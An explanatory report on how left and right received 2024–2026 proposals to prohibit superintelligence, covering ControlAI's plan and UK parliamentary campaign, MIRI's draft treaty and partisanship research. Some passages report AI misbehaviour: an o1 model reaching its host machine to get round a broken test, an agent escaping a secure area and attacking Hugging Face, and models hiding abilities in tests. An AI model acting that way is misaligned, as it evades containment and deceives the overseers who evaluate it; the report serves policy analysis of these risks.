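# How the Left and the Right Received Proposals to Prohibit Superintelligence, 2024–2025

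## What a ban would mean and why a party split was expected

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. In 2024 and 2025, three organisations proposed that governments forbid anyone to build it. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, published a plan called "A Narrow Path". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, drafted an international agreement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement in October 2025 that people from both the American right and left signed.

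Those signatures ran against a common expectation that the parties would split over a ban. Political issues in the United States tend to become associated with one party, and a demand to outlaw the main goal of some of the country's richest companies seemed likely to follow that pattern. The signatures alone do not settle whether the expectation was wrong, because a party that ignores a proposal has neither supported nor opposed it, and a celebrity's signature does not show how a senator would vote.

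### Superintelligence and four kinds of demand

A ban must define what it forbids, and the proposals do this differently. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of FLI, begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), often glossed as "human-level AI". He finds that gloss too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He defines AGI as the combination of three properties, each at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A chess program can be superhuman and still lack autonomy and generality. Superintelligence is further along the same scale. Aguirre describes systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation, so that they might replace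 whole companies or nations.

Campaigners make four kinds of demand about such systems, and people often confuse them in public debate. Safety standards regulate how companies develop AI, but let a company build as powerful a model as it likes if it tests the model, reports the results or accepts liability for harm. A pause temporarily halts development above some level of capability. A conditional prohibition is a legal ban that governments may lift once stated conditions hold, such as a scientific consensus that the technology is safe. A permanent ban stays in force unless it is repealed.

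A pause can be narrow. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI wrote that this would not ban AI research in general and concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

In practice, these kinds of ban overlap. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (where much of the AI safety community debates strategy), sorts past moratoria by how they ended. Some ended quickly, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Others became indefinite bans in law. The post argues that campaigning for an unspecified pause makes an indefinite one more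 likely, and that this would probably do net harm. Conditional prohibitions are similarly ambiguous. If nobody can ever meet the conditions, the prohibition is effectively permanent, and opponents have every reason to describe it that way from the start.

The standard objection to short halts is different. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's overview of the 2023 debate, critics argue that China will catch up if the United States stops and China does not, and that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. The benefit of a short halt is extra time for research on controlling AI and for political preparation.

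Party politics affects all four demands because of the legal form they would take. *We're Not Ready*, another forum post from that debate, includes a guess that a pause would be bad if it were patchily enforced and relied on executive orders "likely to be overturned next time the party in power changed". On that view, a prohibition needs support from both parties just to outlast one administration.

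### Three levels of support

Public figures are the easiest supporters to win, because commentators, retired officials, clergy and entertainers can sign a statement without casting a vote or answering to a party whip. When they come from both left and right, the support is cross-partisan. The word "bipartisan" is best reserved for support from serving legislators of both main parties, who have leaders, donors and primary elections to think about. Voter support is separate from both, since a poll can find that most voters in each party favour something that neither party's legislators will back.

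Party can divide members of Congress over AI at nearly the same time as it has little effect on voters' views. Four political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled the public in April 2025, expecting a party divide over strict AI regulation. They found that party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology and demographics (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS set out to record the views of every member of Congress and got results it called strikingly partisan. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, many Republicans talk about keeping pace with China, and Representative Troy Downing of Montana describes Democrats as wanting "a heavier hand in regulation". Neither project was about a ban on superintelligence, but their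 results suggest that voters' views on AI were a poor guide to those of Congress, and vice versa.

### How a proposal becomes one party's property

The expectation of backlash rests on a sequence of events that political scientists have studied on other issues:

1. A drastic proposal attracts attention that a technical rule would not.
2. Opponents tie it to one party, through its best-known supporters, its funders or its resemblance to an older quarrel.
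3. Leaders and friendly media of the other party send a partisan cue, a signal that tells their voters what to think.
4. Voters who had no firm view sort themselves to match, and legislators who cross the line begin to pay for it.

Most of the evidence on cues and sorting comes from climate change. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that on subjects few people can judge for themselves, voters save effort by following their party and the media they already prefer. The risk from superintelligence is surely such a subject. To find out whose cues matter, Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared a measure of climate scepticism built from nearly 200 opinion polls going back to 1986 with an automated analysis of news content, and ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans. Scepticism moved together with cues from party leaders,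 especially Democrats, including among Republican voters. Republicans were reacting against the other side's leaders. If AI works the same way, a warm endorsement from a leading Democrat could hurt a ban on the right as much as an attack from a leading Republican.

People disagree about how inevitable a party split is. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote a report on the American environmental movement partly to draw lessons for AI safety. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his argument, environmentalism was popular before it was partisan, and the split came from choices. Environmentalists courted Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Several badly designed bills then gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. *A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* disputes this history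 and finds "critical flaws" in the report, which the reviewer would have rejected for an academic conference. If Heninger is right, campaigners for a ban could avoid a split by recruiting on both sides early.

For AI, the closest evidence comes from American state legislatures. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021–22 and traced how AI bills became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They name four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they pick, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue lands in. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial illustrates the first trigger. The bill met resistance while its supporters talked about racial bias. They removed the requirement to show that the tools were free from bias but kept a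 transparency requirement, and the bill then passed with votes from both parties. A 2021 Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI, which centred on discrimination, passed on a party-line vote.

The triggers suggest both agreement and division over a ban on superintelligence. Jacobson and colleagues found agreement easiest where legislators saw AI as creating a new problem instead of worsening an old, already polarised one, and a machine that could end human control of the future would be a very new problem. But a ban is the strictest form of regulation, and 67% of the Democrats in their survey preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, against 38% of Republicans. These percentages are rough, because only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part, but the case studies show the same pattern. In Illinois, both parties accepted a 2019 rule that employers notify applicants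 about AI in video interviews, but two years later a bloc of Republicans voted against requiring employers to report applicants' race.

Politicians may also be able to appeal to voters' beliefs about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as an economic threat leaned towards restrictive policies, including bans on some automated systems, while optimists leaned towards retraining and education. The two outlooks were associated with existing political preferences. However, the study concerns jobs and prices, and fear of unemployment differs from fear of superintelligence.

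### Who predicted a backlash

Worry about politicization was common in the AI safety community, and many forum posts discussed it. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, starts from the claim that issues in America "become politicized almost by default". Its main parallel is gun control. Experts and officials treated guns mostly as a matter of crime and public safety until 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. Laws then grew more extreme in both directions. The author thought AI safety had so far avoided this, and most feared that it would become associated with AI ethics (work on bias in AI models, for example), which Americans see as a left-wing concern. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, by a campaigner with a background in climate and economic equality,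 is more pessimistic, warning that if AI becomes a fight between left and right, "we're in a lot of trouble, yet almost inevitably it is becoming that".

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, made the fullest prediction. In April 2025, Pethokoukis (2025), in *The political economy of AI*, quoted him calling the path ahead "a lot more politically treacherous than most observers give it credit for". On 3 September, weeks before FLI's statement, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* gave several reasons why a popular campaign was "quite likely to do more harm than good".

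One of Leicht's concerns was guilt by association. "A movement creates ammunition," he wrote, because rousing the public takes uncomfortable alliances and overheated language, and opponents would blame moderate organisations too for every misstep. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubted that anyone would see AI safety groups that way, because they shared funders.

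He also thought that organised campaigning would undermine existing support, because politicians take spontaneous anger as a sign of wider public feeling but discount it once they learn that someone paid to arouse it. By his account, senior administration officials were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing advice they could trace to it.

His remaining reasons concerned a mass movement's goals. Such a movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and those causes could take it over. It would also cling to its original demands. He pointed out that if a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

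Leicht predicted a backlash, but not quite that Republicans would attack a ban as a Democratic scheme. He expected discredit and capture, with hostility from an administration that was already sceptical. He was also writing about movement-building in general, not a particular text, and the forum posts are broader still, since they deal with AI safety as a whole. These writers gave reasons for their expectation, but none made a testable forecast about a specific proposal. Leicht kept to his view in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. He argued in *Press Play To Continue* that such efforts would probably fail and leave behind "a much worse environment of AI politics".

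### Earlier calls to stop

The predictions had some history to draw on, although it was less partisan than one might guess. When FLI released its pause letter in March 2023, more than 1,100 people had signed. The prominent signatories named by Fortune (2023) came from the technology industry: Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Six months later, the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

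That same week, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went much further, arguing in TIME that without an indefinite halt to AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Both demands came up at the White House on 30 March 2023, as *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wished. Jean-Pierre, speaking for President Biden, pointed to the administration's existing Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to a "comprehensive process", and announced nothing new. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's line and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" She again referred to the comprehensive process. The laughter made the headlines in Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up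 Briefing Room With Grilling* and The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023).

Doocy, a reporter from a conservative channel, was questioning a Democratic administration, so the conditions for a party quarrel were present. In the same briefing, Jean-Pierre blamed Republicans over immigration, assault weapons and the federal budget. She did not blame anyone over AI, and Doocy's questions did not link the pause to either party. One briefing is weak evidence, and no bill was before Congress for anyone to oppose. Still, the demand for a halt got plenty of attention and was met with amusement, whereas the theory of backlash predicts a hostile cue.

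In a March 2025 essay, Aguirre calls on society to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence through four measures: an accounting system for the computing power used in AI; hard caps on that power, both for training models and for running them; strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence; and regulation that tightens with risk. He argues that governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The prohibition would be conditional. Humanity might choose to build more powerful systems, but only once it has "the scientific understanding and governance capacity to do so safely". Aguirre compares this with existing limits on nuclear technology and on the bioengineering of humans. He says the political and social will is missing, and he expects it to come from people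 understanding what is happening.

### The party gap and the setting in 2025

There was solid evidence from before 2025 that the parties differed on AI regulation, and some sign that the difference was shrinking. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Republicans were consistently less supportive of government regulation than Democrats. Support rose significantly in 2023, however, and a majority of Republican officials came to favour regulation, which the authors see as some indication that the parties were moving closer together. Officials of both parties had fairly similar views of AI's likely effects, but Republicans were less supportive of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. Regulation in general is much milder than prohibition, so these findings are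 weak evidence of how the same officials would have responded to a ban. They do suggest that a Republican who shared the fears about AI might still oppose a ban.

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which Jacobson and colleagues cite as a sign of the shift in policy under Trump. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October, Republicans were following the administration in casting doubt on any AI regulation, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and corporate power, according to a passage by the technology writers Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025).

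Some voters' views seem to have shifted as well. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily tracking survey, shows Republican support for developing AI overtaking Democratic support from December 2024, the month after the election. It suggests that people may become more favorable to a powerful new technology when their own party controls the government. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split over AI companies, which the two parties' voters had rated about equally in 2024.

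All this made a party split over a ban look more likely, but one Senate vote was evidence against it. Trump's spending and tax bill originally contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. AI companies wanted the moratorium, but Eichen and colleagues recount that seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed it, along with attorneys general and state legislators of both parties, and that the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Leicht credits popular opposition that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee channelled from the right. PauseAI, a protest group that campaigns for a halt, also took part, but its role was tiny compared with Bannon's.

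The vote showed that Republicans were divided over AI, with governors and populists opposing a measure that their own party had written into the president's bill. It is weaker evidence about a ban, because a Republican could vote to protect state AI laws without taking a position on superintelligence. The senators kept the states' power to regulate, which many conservatives would defend on any subject, and endorsed no particular rule. Their allies outside Congress had varied motives. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists copyright, harm to children, unemployment and theology among the concerns of AI sceptics on the right. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, told Transformer that these concerns fall into "two big buckets", acute harms and existential threats, and that the wave of state policy was about immediate harms such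 as chatbots that exploit children.

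## ControlAI's plan "A Narrow Path" and the lawmakers it reached

ControlAI published "A Narrow Path" in October 2024, a year before FLI's statement. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and the plan's lead author, defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and believes that building it with today's knowledge would probably kill everyone. The plan sets out what governments would have to do to stop anyone from building it for at least twenty years.

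### The twenty-year ban

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. According to its summary, the measures in Phase 0 (Safety) should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1 (Stability), countries set up international institutions so that those measures survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), researchers learn to measure and predict machine intelligence and use that knowledge to build "transformative AI under human control". Even Phase 2 does not aim at superintelligence, because Miotti wants AI to remain a tool.

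In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from the same autumn, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the twenty-year figure a "forcing function" because it made ControlAI check whether its measures would hold that long. The figure also allowed for slow governments and big projects' tendency to overrun. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expected it to automate most labour even without superintelligence. The demand is closest to a conditional prohibition, since he would keep the ban until people know how to control superintelligence.

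A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply. Miotti points out that there is no unit of intelligence, so a regulator could not tell in advance which training run would break the ban. Phase 0 therefore adds rules about more specific capabilities. David Wood lists the headings of these rules in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a page on his blog dw2 that also carries his November 2024 posts on the plan.

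One rule forbids AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed, because such an AI might exceed any limit people set. To spare ordinary software, ControlAI applied the rule only to "found systems", programs such as large language models that developers grow by mathematical optimisation instead of writing line by line. Miotti's example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Developers could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and chip designers could still use it. He left the cases in between to the courts, and acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their own engineers.

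Another rule forbids AIs that can break out of their environment, since an AI that escapes makes every other safeguard useless. Miotti cited a test that OpenAI had reported that September. Its o1 model faced a computer security challenge that turned out to be broken. The model gained access to the machine running the challenge and started a new environment where the challenge could be solved. It never left the server, and people disagreed about whether this counted as breaking out, which was one reason Miotti wanted outside inspectors to judge such cases. In a clearer case, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

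Developers would also need a valid safety justification before deploying a model. Miotti compares this to engineers calculating beforehand how many cars a bridge can carry. A program that only reads cancer scans would pass easily. For a general-purpose model, a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry, so the model could not discuss it.

The plan adds three kinds of licence, for training, computing power and applications, and uses computing power as the main proxy for how intelligent a model is. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, so ControlAI added a second test. Regulators would compare a model with human remote workers and, if it outperformed them, treat it as having crossed the compute limit. The plan would also cap the total computing power of each data centre. Anyone trying to cheat would then need years to smuggle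 in enough chips, which would give inspectors time to notice.

Phase 1 borrows from nuclear arms control. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor stocks of computing power and check that countries enforced the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do research too risky for private companies. It would share what it had proved safe with member countries, as a reward for joining. The podcast's host objected that controlling what everyone on Earth may build sounded authoritarian. Miotti replied that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their backyards either, and that letting dangerous AI spread now would require far more intrusive surveillance later.

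### A quiet reception

The plan's first audience was mostly people who already worried about AI. FLI interviewed Miotti, and Wood chaired a webinar with five panellists in November 2024. Newspapers appear to have given the plan little coverage, and neither the left nor the right seems to have attacked it. One forum post asking for opinions on it received no comments.

The criticism that did appear was about whether the plan would work. On a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader argued that a ban on AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the plan's definition of "found systems" excluded most software. One reply was that the definition still seemed to cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI. Another reader doubted that monitoring large data centres would stop progress in algorithms. A third checked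 the sources for four factual claims in the introduction and found adequate support for two.

Wood's audience asked about power between states. ControlAI had proposed an executive board on which major states would hold permanent vetoes, as in the UN Security Council. One questioner thought this would make wide compliance impossible, and blamed the veto for the failure of plans to control nuclear technology in 1946. Panellist Robert Whitfield answered that states would agree to a treaty with vetoes much sooner than to one without them, and that a stronger treaty could follow. In June 2025, participants in a "red-teaming" event looked for the plan's weak points. A reviewer credited one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), with showing that models might hide their abilities in tests and that states had too little reason to join the treaty.

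None of these critics objected on party grounds, but that is weak evidence of cross-party appeal, because the plan barely got the attention that a partisan backlash requires. Few politicians had any reason to read it, and it came out in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign. At most, its reception shows that publishing a demand to outlaw superintelligence does not by itself start a partisan dispute.

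### The British signatures

ControlAI then took its case to legislators in person. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that in Britain it started with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on Parliament. The post's author, lgonza, belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and much of the data comes from ControlAI. Staff wrote to members of Parliament (MPs) and peers, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed.

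ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services, and adds: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends by calling on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

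More than 100 politicians had signed by December 2025. By 5 May 2026, lgonza counted 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. At the end of July, Ahmed still put the total at "more than 125". This was fast for a British campaign. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians.

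ControlAI describes the signatories as cross-party but publishes their names without party labels. The list names 44 MPs, who divide as follows by the party for which they won their seats in 2024:

| Party | Signatories | MPs elected in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
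| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

Support in the Commons crosses party lines but leans heavily left. Every MP elected as a Green or for Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, signed. So did about 6% of Labour MPs and 2.5% of Conservative MPs, the latter being Sir John Whittingdale, Sir Desmond Swayne and Bob Blackman.

Conservatives are the largest group among the peers on the list, with about 17 of 44, but only three of the MPs on it are Conservatives. The Conservative peers include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Earl Howe. Peers do not face voters or local party members, so signing is less politically risky for them. The difference might also reflect which lawmakers ControlAI happened to reach, and because so few Conservative MPs are on the list, a few more meetings could change the comparison.

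Ministers were much harder to reach than backbenchers. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

### Parliament debates a ban

MPs held a general debate on AI safety in December 2025, and the Lords held two debates in January 2026. The peers who opened the Lords debates both thanked ControlAI for its help.

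On 8 January, the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces parliamentary proceedings, shows support from several sides. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said. The Green peer Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and spoke about power cuts and undersea cables instead. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, came closest to a partisan attack. He accused the Labour government of stalling on the binding rules it had promised and complained that the delay left businesses uncertain, but he did not criticise the idea of a ban.

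Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. The second transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that opinions differed within parties as much as between them. Lord Stevenson, also Labour, hoped the minister would confirm that there was no plan to suppress superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term while Trump was in the White House. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, saw a moratorium and binding international rules as the only hope. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and wanted an ethics commission. The Bishop of Hereford considered a moratorium the only safe course.

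Short debates like these do not end in a vote, so they do not test anyone's party loyalty. An amendment tabled in March 2026 came closer to doing so. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, on the left of Labour, and Swayne, on the right of the Conservatives. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, which is a much milder measure than a ban on developing dangerous systems.

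### What the signatories endorsed

The politicians who signed ControlAI's statement endorsed the view that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement does not include a ban, a twenty-year term, or the plan's licences, compute limits, international agency, and rules on AIs that escape or improve AIs. Of the four kinds of demand, the signatories' request counts as one for safety standards.

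They also asked for binding regulation, which the governing Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 manifesto. Labour MPs could therefore sign without departing from party policy, and Conservatives could embarrass the government by signing. That probably helped ControlAI collect names across parties, but it makes the names weaker evidence of support for prohibition.

Some signatories want less than a ban. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the push for formal recognition of the threat, told Ahmed that success would mean "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", "guardrails", and recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Fairfax, Goldsmith, Hunt, the Bishop of Hereford and Sobel, who also signed, have gone further and called for a prohibition or a moratorium. In the first Lords debate, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, said that "numerous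 UK parliamentarians" had called for a prohibition until people know how to control superintelligence. If he meant ControlAI's signatories, he overstated what they had signed.

ControlAI openly seeks a ban. Its page about its British work calls for one and lists the signatories as supporters of its campaign on extinction risk. Its strategy papers suggest how it would answer the objection that the signatories endorsed something weaker than a ban. One of these papers, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, proposes that individual countries act first and then build pressure for a treaty. Briefings and signatures come early, and lgonza describes them as the top of a funnel that leads to action in Parliament. On this view, the statement was a way to recruit legislators who might later propose a ban.

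In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* in July 2026, Sobel announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and separately described the coalition of over 125 as supporting "binding regulations". On 8 September he introduced the bill, which ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* goes much further than the statement. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly worked towards such a system could face life in prison, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Good intentions would be no defence. Like the 2024 plan, the bill forbids the automation of AI research.

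The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely do, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The government declined to back this one on the day Sobel introduced it, saying a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). ControlAI can fairly claim that its method turned at least one signatory into the sponsor of a ban, and a few members of the Lords have also called for a ban or a moratorium in their own words. But signing the statement does not by itself show that the other signatories support a ban, and Labour MPs now have a reason to hesitate because their own government has declined to back one.

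### Briefings in Congress

ControlAI's American campaign is smaller and has produced fewer results. By May 2026, lgonza reports, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had spent about nine months on it and had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, roughly one in six. lgonza gives no party breakdown for these meetings and no count of signatures. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers over a similar period, and several hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed.

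By late July 2026, members of both American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which had a similar purpose to Sobel's amendment. ControlAI's briefings may have helped, but Sobel linked the American interest in shutdown powers to the attack on Hugging Face. ControlAI has had meetings in Congress, but it is much less clear than in Britain whether the people it met would support a ban and which party they belong to.

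## MIRI's book and draft treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and took the case for a ban to a much larger audience than ControlAI's plan had reached. MIRI researchers wrote two legal texts to accompany it. A draft treaty appeared on the book's website at the launch, and a fuller international agreement followed in November.

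The book argues that companies grow AI models through automated training instead of designing them line by line, so nobody can choose the goals a model ends up with. Training rewards success, and models that pursue goals tend to succeed. A superintelligence with its own goals would want the resources that people need, and people would lose to it as they lose to a chess program. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for a worldwide halt.

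### Who would be in charge

The two legal texts share most of their articles and their main numerical limits, but they put different people in charge. The September text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Its fifteen-member executive council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions need only a majority. *A Tentative Draft* acknowledges that its writers are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

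The November text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drops the agency and gives control to an Executive Council. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. The Council can choose to admit other countries.

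The September draft would let a company start a medium-sized training run if the agency had not responded to its request for permission within 30 days. The November agreement would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so an American company could not start such a run without a Chinese official's consent, and vice versa.

Both texts define superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A regulator can't test for that safely, so under both texts, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the other parties will assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence.

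### How the agreement would work

The agreement limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Like ControlAI's plan, it uses compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. It also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites, using Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as the unit.

| What the agreement measures | Threshold | Consequence |
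| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by both powers' inspectors, monitoring |
| Training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Group of chips in one place or networked together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

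A developer planning a training run in the monitored range must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The threshold changed during drafting. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to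 Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put it at eight.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility. Normally, only countries inside the agreement could buy chips, which would give other countries a reason to join.

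Owners could keep using their chips to run existing models. To check that nobody was secretly training a new one, the Technical Body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. It could also slow the connections between chips, because large training runs need chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

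Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limits on compute, as they would under ControlAI's plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on methods for training across scattered computers. The September draft also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November text covers such work only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly allows work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

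To enforce the research rules, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services. Under the September draft, a majority of the fifteen-member council could have ordered an inspection.

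The last part of the mechanism covers anyone who tries to build superintelligence anyway, inside or outside the agreement. Members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory. The Council would review each action, but the member would not need its permission first. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

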